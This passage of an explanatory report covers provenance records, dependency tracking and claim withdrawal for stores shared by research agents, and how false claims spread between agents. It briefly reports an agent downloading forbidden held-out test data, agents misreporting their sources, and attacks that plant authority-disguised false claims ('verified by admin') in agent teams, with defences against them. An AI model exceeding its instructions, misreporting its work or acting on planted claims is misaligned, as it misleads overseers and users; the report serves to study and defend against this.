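An operator can use an existing format for these records, a web standard called PROV that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV describes everything in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing such as a dataset, a log or a claim. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities, such as a training run. An agent is anyone or anything responsible for an activity, including people and organisations as well as research agents.

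Named relations connect them. In B's record, the main ones would be:

- *used* links a training run to the dataset and the code;
- *wasGeneratedBy* links a log to the run that produced it;
- *wasDerivedFrom* links claim C-412 to the logs;
- *wasAssociatedWith* links the run to agent B;
- *actedOnBehalfOf* links agent B to the operator.

Software can follow the links backwards to find what a claim came from, or forwards to find what came from it.

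*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) explains that database researchers also distinguish where a value came from, which records justify it (the "why") and how a calculation produced it. For B's one-point gain, the "where" is a set of log lines, the "why" is the runs being compared, and the "how" is a subtraction of two averages. The misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found would have failed a check of the "where".

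PROV can express that a claim came from a log, but not that the log is good evidence for the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers trace what agents do, therefore adds two relations, one for evidence that supports a claim and one for evidence that contradicts it. It keeps both separate from influence. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can influence the agent's actions without being evidence for any claim.

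A nanopublication applies the same idea to a single statement. It has three parts: the assertion, its provenance, and information about the publication, such as who created it and when. Biologists have used the format for statements such as "this gene is associated with this disease". In a store of agent findings, C could cite one of B's claims without citing the rest of B's paper. Many nanopublications also have an identifier calculated from their content, so a reader can tell if somebody has altered a copy.

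The drawback is that the assertion normally has to fit a structured form, and many research claims don't fit one easily. "Halving the learning rate helps" is simple to encode, but the conditions under which it was tested are harder. An agent that leaves out the dataset or model size has published a much broader claim than it tested.

### What the software logs and what the agent reports

The software that runs B can fill in most of B's record, because it already has the run numbers, versions and times. Premises are harder to record. The software can log every claim that B opened, or B can report which claims it relied on. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the software logs, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares, and they consider the declared links the weakest.

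A log of everything an agent read includes claims its result doesn't rest on. B opened seven claims and relied on one. If the store treated all seven as premises, and earlier agents had worked the same way, B's claim would appear to have up to 7 + 49 + 343 = 399 ancestors within three generations, when it has three. An error in any of the 399 would then cast doubt on B's claim.

An agent's own report can leave out a source that mattered or name one that the agent never opened. Such reports are especially unreliable when the agent has done something it shouldn't have. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system whose software saves a checkpoint after every query. In one project, an agent predicting how mutations affect proteins downloaded the held-out test data despite instructions not to. An auditing agent later traced some cached predictions to the download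 and identified the round in which it happened.

*MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar trade-off in assistants that store facts about a person. A memory that tracked whole sources, such as the entire calendar, marked more than 99% of the unchanged facts as possibly out of date. A memory that tracked only the records the model had cited missed 16.9% of the changed facts after records were revised, and 32.4% after the person redefined terms such as "close friend".

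Most of those misses occurred because new records that belonged in the answer arrived after the model had made its citations, not because it cited carelessly. Research claims such as "this is the best method so far" or "nobody has found a counterexample" have the same problem, because they depend on everything the store contains. For such claims, the record should include the search so that software can repeat it.

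It makes sense to keep both lists, label every link as logged or declared, and compare the two. If B declares a source that isn't in the log, B either invented it or remembered it from training. Another test is to give the model only its declared sources and see whether it reaches the same answer. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026), the three older models tested did so in only 53% to 74% of cases.

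The log also has to be stored where research agents can't edit it. But when Wang and colleagues compared logging and provenance systems, they found that the systems' descriptions didn't mention signatures or other protection against later changes.

### What Lean can list

In the proof assistant Lean, nobody has to choose between the two lists, because Lean accepts a finished proof only if it contains a reference to every earlier theorem it uses. Software can follow these references back to the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof.

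In Lean, the command *#print axioms* lists the axioms that a theorem depends on. According to Lean's language reference, a complete proof should depend on no axioms beyond three standard ones. If the list contains *sorryAx*, the proof of the theorem, or of something it depends on, is unfinished. The editor can show check marks beside a theorem even when one of its dependencies is incomplete, so checking the list is safer.

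Suppose A leaves a lemma unproved, B uses the lemma to prove a theorem, and C uses B's theorem to prove another. Lean would list the placeholder for the missing proof among the things C's theorem depends on, even though C never saw A's work. In a store of experiments, nothing would warn C that A had run each method only once.

Lean's list covers only one proof of a theorem. Another proof might avoid an axiom or unfinished lemma that the first one uses, so the list gives one support set, and any others must come from another source.

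The list also leaves out assumptions in the theorem's own statement. On a Lean forum, Pechersky and Rute (2022) discussed the theorem "if 1 = 2, then 3 = 4", which has a valid proof and depends on no axioms. If an agent slipped a false condition into a theorem, the list would not show it. Rute (2025) also warns that the command's code may have bugs and proposes an independent tool that would, among other things, compare the theorem's statement with a reference version.

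No procedure is as exact for empirical claims, mainly because an experiment runs whether or not anyone has written down its assumptions. B's result rests on the assumptions that the test labels are correct, that no test examples got into the training data and that the library calculates accuracy properly. B may not have thought about any of these, and no program can extract them from B's paper the way Lean extracts axioms from a proof.

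It's also hard to tell whether a source made a difference. As Wang and colleagues point out, this depends on what the agent would have done without the source, which a log can't record. Testing it would mean removing the source and rerunning the agent, probably several times, since agents behave differently from run to run. Even then, the test would measure only influence, and a source can lead an agent to try a method without giving any reason to believe the method works.

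Software can trace the computation much more reliably, including which files a program opened and which results it wrote. An operator can therefore come close to Lean's standard in recording where a number came from, but not in recording what has to be true for a conclusion to hold.

### Three documents with one source

Information about support disappears quickly when agents summarise each other. A's original report said that easy-first training had scored two points higher in one run of each method. Three other agents then pass this on:

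- E reads A and writes: "A found that training on easy examples first raises accuracy by two points."
- F reads E and writes: "Training on easy examples first raises accuracy by about two points."
- G reads F and writes: "It is well established that easy examples should come first."

E drops the number of runs, F drops A's name, and G drops the size of the effect. Agent H then searches the store, finds their documents, and counts three confirmations.

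This can make a large difference to what H believes. Suppose H starts with a 10% chance that the trick works, and each independent report like A's multiplies the odds by four. One report raises the chance to 31%, and three would raise it to 88%. H should put the chance at 31%, because E, F and G ran no experiments.

If each summary keeps a link to the document it summarises, software can trace all three back to A's two runs. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) counts two claims as independent only if both trace back to original sources that the store recognises and they share none of those sources.

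The rule works only if the links are correct. If the store recorded everything an agent read as a premise, a replication with entirely new runs would share a source with the original once the second agent read A's report, so it would not count as independent. But if the records left out a data-processing script that two experiments shared, both results could contain the same bug and still count as independent.

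Double counting is part of a wider problem that He and Yu address in their work on what assistants with long-term memory say about themselves and their users. For example, an assistant might read an untrusted web page claiming that the user likes to share data publicly. It stores the claim in a summary with nothing to support it, and weeks later tells the user, "You asked me to share this."

He and Yu therefore distinguish between whether a claim is stored, whether it is supported and whether it is true. Each entry in the store has a type, such as observation, attributed report, model's prior belief or hypothesis. An entry that rests on a hypothesis or an unverified document can't become an observation, however often agents repeat it. Before the assistant says anything about its user, a separate program looks for current evidence and classifies the statement as supported, unknown or unavailable.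 It also notes outdated evidence and conflicting sources. "Unknown" means only that the store lacks adequate evidence, so the statement may still be true.

In a research store, this would let G's sentence stay as a record of what G wrote but stop H from presenting it as a finding. H could report that one agent had observed a two-point difference in a single comparison.

He and Yu tested their rules on 24 cases, 19 of which contained a statement that the program should block or qualify. Three of the 19 involved double counting. A simple rule that accepted whatever was available let all 19 through, and one that checked source labels let through 18. He and Yu's program blocked or qualified all 19 and let through all five properly supported statements.

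This evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because He and Yu wrote both the rules and the cases. The program also received the cases in structured form. A working system would first have to extract claims from ordinary prose, and a mistake there could invalidate every later step.

### Traces that auditors can search

A trace can contain all the evidence and still be hard to use. Queen and colleagues compared the traces of three systems that had worked on the same task, classifying stars whose brightness varies: DiscoveryAgent; Kosmos, an autonomous AI scientist; and a general-purpose coding agent that received repeated prompts to continue.

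The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 of them, for instance by inflating a number or deleting a caveat. They did this five times with different selections. AI auditors running on three versions of GPT-5.6 then received the claims and the system's trace and had to find the altered claims.

The systems organised their traces very differently. DiscoveryAgent kept a separate record of each query with its result, saved versions of the code alongside, and maintained a running summary of the findings. Kosmos supplied 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and other files. The coding agent left one large working directory of accumulated logs, code and results.

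The strongest auditor reached an F1 score of 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's trace. F1 combines the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged with the share of flagged claims that had been altered, and an auditor that flagged every claim would score 0.67 here. The strongest auditor scored lower on the other two traces, and the weaker auditors scored lower still on those. With only the reports, the strongest auditor scored 0.27 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.14 for Kosmos and 0.32 for the coding agent.

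Auditors missed some errors because of how the evidence was stored. In the Kosmos report, the researchers had changed the reported coverage of one wavelength band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true value was in a separate file that the relevant summary only pointed to. In the coding agent's report, the researchers had deleted a warning that the agent had used the same validation data both to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion. The evidence was still in the trace but scattered across separate experiments. A store can avoid this by requiring each caveat to be in the same record as the number it qualifies.

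The comparison is limited because Queen and colleagues were testing their own system on a single task, and the three reports contained different claims, some easier to check than others. DiscoveryAgent kept its advantage when the researchers compared claims of similar difficulty, but the traces also differed in content, so layout may not explain the whole gap.

Half of the claims were also false, which makes the auditor's flags look more reliable than they would be in most stores. In a store where 5% of the claims were false, an auditor that caught 96.5% of false claims and wrongly flagged 3.5% of sound ones would be right about only 59% or so of the claims it flagged. The experiment tested only whether reports matched their traces, not whether the research was sound.

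Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors in an agent-written paper that contained 36 planted ones. The four who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 each. The four who also had the checkpoints and an AI auditor found an average of 3.5 each, which is still only about a tenth of the errors. The researchers had told the first group not to use AI tools, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the checkpoints and how much from the AI.

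## Withdrawing a result and reviewing what depends on it

Suppose the operator decides to withdraw agent A's claim that training on easy examples first adds two points, because B's runs have ruled out a gain of that size. If the operator deletes only that claim, C's explanation of why easy examples should come first stays in the store, and readers can't tell from its text that the result it explains has been withdrawn. Deleting everything that used A's claim would also remove B's finding about the learning rate, even though B's runs with ordinary training are enough to support it.

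When a result is withdrawn, most existing software deletes too little of what depends on it. Orogat (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, compared the main kinds of database and agent memory and found none that fully re-evaluates dependent facts when one fact changes. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six agent memory systems by deleting a source, correcting it, or changing a tool that stored procedures relied on. Afterwards, agents could still access between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items. They counted everything downstream of the change, so some of those items may still have had good support. Human scientists also keep relying on withdrawn results, as the favourable citations of the retracted omega-3 trial show.

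### Truth maintenance

Tracking which conclusions depend on which premises is an old problem in AI. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, trace it to Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) and a later design by Johan de Kleer (1986).

Doyle's program keeps one or more reasons for each belief, and each reason lists the premises it needs. A belief is "in" if at least one of its reasons has all its premises in. When a premise goes out, the program revisits every belief that used it and looks for another reason whose premises are all in. If there is none, that belief goes out too, and the program checks the beliefs that used it in the same way.

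Before any assumption is withdrawn, De Kleer's program traces each belief back to the starting assumptions and stores the smallest sets of them that support it. After a withdrawal, a belief survives if at least one of its sets doesn't contain the withdrawn assumption, so the program doesn't have to search for another reason to hold it.

In the following example, A, B and C are experiments. Either A or B alone is enough to support claim Z, while claim W needs both A and C. Claim V uses Z and W as premises, and claim U uses Z and experiment C.

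To find V's support sets, the program combines each support set of Z with each support set of W. Combining {A} with {A, C} gives {A, C}, and combining {B} with {A, C} gives {A, B, C}. The program drops {A, B, C} because {A, C} is already enough. For U, the program adds C to each of Z's support sets.

| Claim | Premises | Support sets | After withdrawing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | A alone, or B alone | {A}, {B} | Survives through {B} |
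| W | A and C | {A, C} | Falls |
| V | Z and W | {A, C} | Falls |
| U | Z and C | {A, C}, {B, C} | Survives through {B, C} |

Deleting only A would have left W and V in the store, while deleting everything that ever used A would also have removed Z and U. V is removed even though its premise Z stays, because V also depends on W.

Tracing support back to the experiments also keeps claims from counting as supported only because they cite each other. Suppose two claims cite each other and one of them also cites A. After A is withdrawn, each claim still cites the other, so software that checks only direct citations might keep both. But no remaining set of experiments supports either claim, so both should be withdrawn too.

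Databases can get the same result without storing support sets by using delete-and-rederive, a method from 1993. The database first deletes everything that used the withdrawn entry, then restores whatever it can derive again from what remains. In the example, it would delete Z, W, V and U, then restore Z from B, and U from Z and C.

Working backwards from a false conclusion is harder. If a replication shows that V is false, withdrawing either A or C would remove it. Withdrawing A would also remove W, and withdrawing C would also remove both W and U. Choudhary (2026) notes in *Keep Your Receipts* that finding the smallest deletion is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The smallest deletion may also be the wrong one, because C could be the faulty experiment, or both experiments could be fine and the mistake could lie in the step from Z and W to V.

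### Support sets written by a language model

These methods work only if the recorded support is correct, and a language model doesn't record any unless asked. Choudhary's system, PolyGraph, requires the model to list alternative support sets in the same call that creates an item, and keeps at most eight sets per item. The limit is needed because the sets multiply. A claim with ten premises, each with two support sets, can have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Dropping some sets can make an item look less well supported than it is, but never better supported.

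Choudhary tested PolyGraph on 300 abstracts of cancer papers, including 61 from retracted papers. Claude Sonnet turned the abstracts into a knowledge graph with several layers by extracting claims, merging different names for the same thing, and summarizing groups of related entities. Software applied fixed rules to the claims to add further links. The finished graph had 24,381 items.

Choudhary measured the damage from the retracted papers by running 300 searches and counting those whose top ten results included an item that should have been removed. Before any cleanup, 32.2% of the searches had such an item in their top ten. The usual method, which deletes only claims taken directly from withdrawn papers, reduced the share to 28.0%. A second test withdrew every statement that used one type of relation, to simulate finding that relation unsound. In that test the usual method left the share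 unchanged at 36.8%, because the items that still needed to be removed were derived links and summaries.

Rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers would leave out everything extracted from them, but it would also replace many items unrelated to the retraction, including some that other agents might already have used. This is because a language model doesn't build the same graph twice. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items and had no summary in common, while removing the 61 retracted papers changed only 6,248 items.

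PolyGraph uses the stored support sets to process a withdrawal in 1 to 21 milliseconds without calling a model. But the model wrote those sets itself, so Choudhary checked them with an audit by re-derivation. For every merge or summary whose support sets include withdrawn evidence, the audit shows the model only the remaining evidence and asks, five times, whether it would still reach the same conclusion. The item survives if the model says yes at least four times and falls if it says yes at most once. Two or three yes answers leave it undecided.

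The table shows how often the support sets gave the same answer as the audit, excluding undecided items. The number of items in each test is in brackets.

| What the support sets are for | Retracted papers | Withdrawn relation |
|---|---|---|
| A merge of two names | 68% (21) | 85% (29) |
| A whole summary | 33% (7) | 36% (25) |
| One sentence of a summary | 100% (62) | 88% (124) |

Support for narrow claims was fairly reliable, but support for whole summaries was wrong about two thirds of the time, and every error kept a summary that should have been removed. The main cause was the format, in which the model listed evidence for individual sentences but the software treated each piece as enough to support the entire summary. If a paper supported one sentence out of four, the summary stayed even when the other three had lost their support.

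Asking for separate support sets for each sentence fixed most of this. PolyGraph could then delete individual sentences and keep 33 of the 35 affected summaries. But the model also wrote 857 sentences of about seven words each, where it had previously written 181 of about sixteen. Summaries written this way may not suit a store whose explanations have to be readable.

For the main search test, Choudhary used a simpler policy that relied on the support sets for merges and derived links and deleted every affected summary. After the retractions, 0.4% of searches returned an item that should have been removed, and after the relation was withdrawn, 0.8% did. The searches still found at least 99.8% of what a perfect cleanup would have returned. Most of the improvement came from using support sets at all, since relying on all of them, including those for summaries, already reduced these shares to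 0.8% and 2.1%. Deleting everything that mentioned withdrawn evidence eliminated contamination and lost at most 1.6 percentage points of what the searches should have found. This small loss would probably be larger in a store where hundreds of results descend from one baseline.

The support sets made up about a quarter of the text the model generated and cost an estimated 30 cents for the whole graph. That is cheap enough to make them worth trying in a research store, although the evidence comes from one author and some of the samples are tiny. Support for merges was again more reliable than support for summaries in ten further random withdrawals, a set of US Supreme Court opinions, and a graph built by Claude Opus 5.5. The share of summary support sets that wrongly kept an item ranged from 8% to 88%, so an operator would have to repeat the audit for their own model and prompts.

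The audit also has a more basic limit, which Choudhary acknowledges: it tests what the model would write again, which can differ from what the remaining sources support. A model may repeat a claim it learned in training even when no source for it remains. This is a particular problem with retracted papers, because the model may have learned the claim from the retracted paper itself. Finding such cases would require comparing the surviving items with their sources, which nobody has done for PolyGraph.

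### Why a dependent of a false claim may still be true

A dependency record shows which claims a withdrawal could affect. Anand (2026), in *Impact Is Not Invalidation*, measured how many actually become false when software changes. The claims were tests, short programs that assert something about a library, such as what a function returns. Of 10,369 tests that had passed before a change to the library, only 184 (1.8%) failed when Anand reran them afterwards.

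Anand tried to predict which claims had become false using a tool that records which lines of code each test runs. In a sample where a quarter of the claims had become false, the tool caught 87% of the false claims, but only 41.5% of the claims it selected were false. At the natural rate of 1.8%, fewer than 4% of the selected claims would be false.

Anand got much better results by showing a language model one claim and asking whether it still held. The cheapest model's alarms were right 79% of the time and Claude Opus 5's were right 97% of the time, but the cheapest model caught only 72% of the false claims, fewer than the tool did. When he asked instead whether the change had altered the program's behaviour, the models' alarms were right about 30% of the time, hardly better than choosing claims at random.

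In a research store, the share of dependents that fail could be much higher than in Anand's software. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (2026) reports an example from a different setting, in which six amendments changed the rules that earlier outputs had followed. Dependency records selected 56 possibly affected outputs, of which 40 needed new content and 16 were still acceptable. Discarding everything tied to an amended document would have removed 120. An operator therefore can't assume that most dependents are sound or that most are false.

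Losing all support doesn't make a claim false. If B had tested the lower learning rate only in combination with A's method, withdrawing A's claim would leave B's finding about a strong baseline without sufficient support, but the lower rate might still help. The store should mark such a claim as unsupported rather than refuted, because another agent might otherwise conclude that lowering the learning rate doesn't work, which nobody has shown.

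Sometimes the evidence needed to decide whether a change affects a stored claim is missing. *EA-Graph* (2026), which describes a memory for coding agents, therefore allows three answers: unaffected, affected, or unprovable.

### Status labels

Instead of choosing between keeping and deleting, a store can label each claim with its current status. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, use five labels in StateGraph, a memory system for personal assistants. Applied to a research store, they could look like this:

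| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Still has sufficient support | B's finding about the learning rate |
| Stale | Has lost its support | C's explanation of the two-point gain |
| Uncertain | Has lost part of its support, and nobody knows whether the rest is enough | Advice that rests partly on A's result and partly on a general argument |
| Needs recomputing | Comes from inputs that have changed | An average that includes A's result |
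| Historical | Was valid at an earlier time | "Best score so far", from last month |

"Needs recomputing" is useful because the software can often make the correction automatically. Suppose an agent averaged five estimates of the gain from easy examples: 2.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 points. The average is 0.6. If A's 2.0 is withdrawn, the software can recompute the average as 0.25 without a new experiment.

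StateGraph labels each link by asking a model whether the dependent claim would still hold if the premise no longer held and all the other evidence stayed the same. The dependence is strict if the claim would fail, and weak if the premise contributes to the claim but the claim wouldn't necessarily fail without it. When a premise is withdrawn, a strict dependent becomes stale or needs recomputing unless it has other support. A weak dependent without other support becomes uncertain, and the system stops tracing the effects there.

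Wang and colleagues tested this on 50 short cases they wrote themselves. StateGraph's false invalidation rate was 5.2%. The rate rose to 25.0% when the system marked every dependent it reached as stale, and to 21.0% when it skipped the search for other support.

These figures are preliminary. The researchers did not record how many times they ran each configuration, and the same model proposed the links, checked them and looked for other support, so it could have repeated one mistake at every stage. StateGraph also inferred the links from conversations, and its search found only 62.5% of the real ones. A research store that logs its premises would avoid much of that inference, but the question about strict and weak dependence would still be worth asking.

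### Rolling back work that used a bad claim

Agents may already have used a claim to make plans, run programs and write reports by the time an operator withdraws it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs such work once someone has identified the faulty memories. The system follows the logged links from each faulty memory to the steps that used it, keeps any step that also has an unaffected source, and discards the rest. It then reruns only the discarded steps that the final answer needs.

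The researchers tested this on 150 artificial shopping, travel and customer-support tasks, using GPT-4o, now an old model. The system corrected 85.3% of the answers. The best alternative, in which a model read the record of the task and decided what to repair, corrected 77.3% and needed many more model calls. On 50 tasks adapted from another benchmark, the system corrected 68.0%, compared with 54.0% for the next best method.

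But many of the repairs didn't last. When the researchers gave the same request to a fresh agent with the repaired memory, the error came back in 26.6% of the corrected cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. Rerunning nearly every step lowered the rate to 7.1%, but took 24 model calls per task, compared with about six for the selective method. (On the adapted tasks, the error came back in only 5.9% of cases.) A correct answer straight after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the memory is clean. An operator can test this by giving a fresh agent the repaired memory and the question that went wrong, then seeing whether it makes the same mistake.

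The system's check for other support was also lenient. The system could keep a plan that fixed a destination and a budget if one unaffected source supported only the destination. PolyGraph kept bad summaries for the same reason. Removing the check raised the share of corrected answers slightly, to 88.0%, but hardly changed how often errors came back, so the leniency probably doesn't explain why they did. More likely, they came back through steps that the system had not rerun.

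Each result in this study comes from a single run. The system also can't undo anything outside its own records. If an agent has already emailed a collaborator or used a compute budget because of a false claim, the operator has to deal with that separately.

### A procedure for withdrawing a claim

Together, these methods suggest a procedure with six steps.

1. Freeze use. As soon as there is good reason to doubt a claim, the store should stop supplying it and all its dependents as premises. MemoRepair, the system by Zhao and colleagues, begins this way, and no affected item stays available to agents while the repair is under way. This guarantee holds only if the dependency records are complete. Freezing also has a price, because many items never come back. Depending on the test, MemoRepair produced replacements that passed its checks for between 5% and 45% of the items it considered repairing,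 and attempting every feasible repair would have raised the upper figure only to 49%. The next two steps should therefore follow quickly, so that sound claims like B's can return to use.

2. Find the dependents. The software has to follow the links all the way, because stopping at direct dependents misses too much. Retinraj (2026), in *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, gave agents simulated purchasing, scheduling and resource-allocation plans of about 15 decisions each, then changed some of the facts. When the agents reviewed only the direct dependents of a change, 9.2% of the plans were entirely correct afterwards. When 30% of the links were missing, none were.

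Links extracted from what the agents had read were also incomplete. An agent that chose supplier A without reading about suppliers B and C left no link to either, although both mattered once A was no longer eligible. With these links, 88% of plans were correct for one model and 73% for another, compared with at least 99% when the agents recomputed everything. The links reduced total cost by only 3% and 10%. In a small store, recomputing everything may be the better choice.

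3. Test for other support. The software removes every support set that contains the withdrawn claim and keeps the dependents that still have one. Long documents need this test sentence by sentence. The remaining support also has to be independent, so the summaries by E, F and G, which all go back to A's two runs, can't rescue a claim that rested on A. For claims that many others use, it is worth giving a model the claim and the remaining sources and asking whether the claim still holds. A person should check a sample of the answers against the sources.

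4. Recompute. Premises have to come before the results that use them, since a repaired result is no better than its inputs. If there isn't enough computing time for everything, the operator can give each repair a value w and a cost c and choose the set with the largest total of w − λc, where λ says how much a unit of cost matters. The set may include a result only if it also includes the repairs that this result needs. Zhao and colleagues show that software can solve this problem exactly. In most of their tests this recovered more than 90% of what repairing everything would have recovered, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

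A recomputation that fails for technical reasons should leave the claim undecided. Choudhary found that the software had saved 13 content-filter refusals as empty answers. Anand at first counted tests as failed when they had never run, so a single change produced 15 false alarms.

5. Notify the agents that read the claim. The retrieval log identifies them, including those that haven't published anything yet. The notice should name the withdrawn claim, the reason and any replacement, because agents often fail to draw the conclusion themselves. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, cite a test in which a memory system failed to adapt to an indirect change in 78.6% of the cases where it had already retrieved the new evidence.

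Agents that were inactive during the withdrawal need their memory checked when they return. Restoring all of it brings back stale claims, and erasing it loses valid ones. TRACE, the system by Xiong and colleagues, instead checks each remembered item against what changed during the absence. In one test, it kept at least 92% of the valid information and rejected at least 98% of the invalid. It had no consistent advantage over simpler memory systems when updates stated explicitly what they replaced, which is another reason to write explicit notices.

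6. Keep the history. The store should hide a withdrawn claim from ordinary searches but keep its text, its links and the reason for the withdrawal. PACMI, the memory system by Wang and colleagues, keeps old records and labels them, and it correctly answered all 100 questions about earlier states in its test. A separate system in the comparison, in which a model rewrote the records in place, answered 42. An auditor who wants to know why C wrote its explanation needs to see what A's claim said at the time. The operator needs the old record too if the withdrawal turns out to be a mistake, because it shows which claims fell only because of it and can now return.

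## Setting rules for how agents use each other's claims

Withdrawing a false claim corrects the store after agents have relied on that claim. An operator can also make agents less likely to rely on false claims by setting rules about what they read before starting work, when other agents see their results, and how much weight to give agreement between agents.

### Why agents adopt false claims

An agent usually encounters a peer's claim while working on its own task. B was trying to improve the baseline when it read that training on easy examples adds two points, so it had no particular reason to question A's number. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that false claims cascade because agents treat each other's output as premises, repetition reinforces a claim, and agents store and reuse unverified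 claims. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes how this can become a loop in which honest agents remember and republish a fabricated claim, other agents find it through search, and the claim outlasts its source.

Repetition can mislead a group even when a judge reviews the evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents shared a feed of truthful evidence that pointed to a false rumour. Acceptance of the rumour stayed above 50% whether the group decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge who could read the original material.

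Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices even when they haven't read each other's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 18 of 30 agents on the same model gave a code branch exactly the same name. The matching names were harmless, but the same tendency also produces shared mistakes.

The survey *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) reports that networks of language models that exchange opinions tend, unlike people, to converge on the accurate answer, because the models are inherently drawn to correct information. This tendency presumably comes from what the models learned in training, so it should help against a wrong date or physical constant, but their training didn't cover whether A's trick works.

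### One false claim in a team of agents

Xie and colleagues measured how a single false claim spreads in six frameworks for building teams of agents. They count an agent as having adopted the claim if its output states the claim or would no longer hold without it. Their model gives the chance sᵢ that agent i holds the claim in the next round:

next sᵢ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ)]

As in the threshold given earlier, δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim and β is the chance that an agent picks it up from one neighbour. The first part of the formula covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers new adoption. The product runs over every agent j whose messages i reads. If β is 0.3, an agent adopts the claim 30% of the time when one neighbour holds it and 66% of the time when three do (1 − 0.7³). The formula gives all three neighbours full weight even if they copied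 the claim from one source. It is also approximate. On logs of simulated attacks, its predictions typically differed from the observed share of adopters by about 17 percentage points.

To compare team structures, the researchers put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. In chains, where each agent hands its work to the next, the claim spread one agent at a time. In stars, where a supervisor coordinates the others, it spread at once to the rest of the team after the supervisor adopted it. In meshes, where every agent reads the whole conversation, it spread within about three steps. By the end, every agent had adopted it in five of the six frameworks, even though some teams included a reviewer. But the teams had only three or four members. Developers also train models to follow their instructions, so a claim in an ordinary message would probably spread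 less easily.

How far a claim spread depended heavily on where it started. In two star-shaped frameworks, a claim that began with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) also found that false content from central agents spreads faster and further. The same is true of correct information. In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (2025), more of the network ended up truthful when influential agents held the correct context. Even if no agent is in charge, a research store has such central points, such as a shared baseline or a survey that every agent reads before starting. These deserve the most careful checks.

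The wording of a false claim also affected how often it reached the final result. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim into an ordinary message, it usually didn't reach the result, but when they added a phrase such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", it did in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth.

One proposed defence is a layer of software that checks each message before it reaches the next agent. The layer splits the message into separate claims and compares each one with a record of where earlier claims came from and which ones it has confirmed. It forwards claims that follow from confirmed ones, and returns claims that contradict them to the sender with the conflicting evidence. The operator chooses one of three modes for handling the remaining, uncertain claims. The lightest forwards them with a warning, the balanced mode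 checks those from influential agents, and the strictest checks all of them.

The paper's abstract says this raised the defence success rate "from a baseline of 0.32 to over 0.89". In the results, 0.32 is the rate for agents that reviewed their own messages before sending them, and 0.89 is the rate for the lightest mode. In a separate test with no defence, the false claim stayed out of the final result in only 2.2% of runs.

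The table shows the share of runs in which the false claim stayed out of the final result, averaged from the paper's detailed results. A "disguised" claim came with a false authority or an invented security warning.

| Defence | Plain claim | Disguised claim | MetaGPT (chain) | AutoGen (mesh) | LangGraph (star) | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 85% | 6% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 32% |
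| Layer, lightest mode | 97% | 86% | 94% | 98% | 76% | 89% |
| Layer, balanced mode | 98% | 90% | 95% | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| Layer, strictest mode | 97% | 93% | 98% | 99.7% | 85% | 94% |

Self-review did almost nothing against disguised claims. It may not have helped with plain ones either, because teams with no defence also kept out most of those. The layer did much better, but its results varied. In LangGraph, the lightest mode stopped only 20% of claims that cited a false authority in data-analysis tasks. That mode took about 50% longer than self-review, and the strictest took about twice as long and processed four times as much text.

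Detecting false claims without blocking them hardly helped. With blocking switched off, only 3.1% of runs ended without the false claim. Blocking too much is also a problem. Two competing defences stopped most false claims, but agent teams using them completed only 5% to 26% of tasks safely.

This kind of layer would probably work less well in a research store. The planted claims concerned things the layer could look up, but most new findings neither follow from confirmed claims nor contradict them. If the confirmed record contained an error, the layer would also send back correct claims that contradicted the error, much as Geoffrey Chang's inverted protein structures kept out conflicting results.

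### When to doubt a peer and when to listen

In one experiment, Anthropic had its Claude models make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the models that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. When the lying rate was set higher, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

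In the other experiment, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two investments, and then voted. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the right option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups on the other models did so in 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected by chance. Yet a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

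Anthropic compares this with human groups, whose members either never mention what only they know or stop pressing it once a consensus forms. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) similarly distinguishes failing to pass on relevant evidence from failing to use it after receiving it. An operator can address the first failure by having every agent write down its evidence before the discussion starts. The second requires a rule that agents respond to each piece of evidence before they vote.

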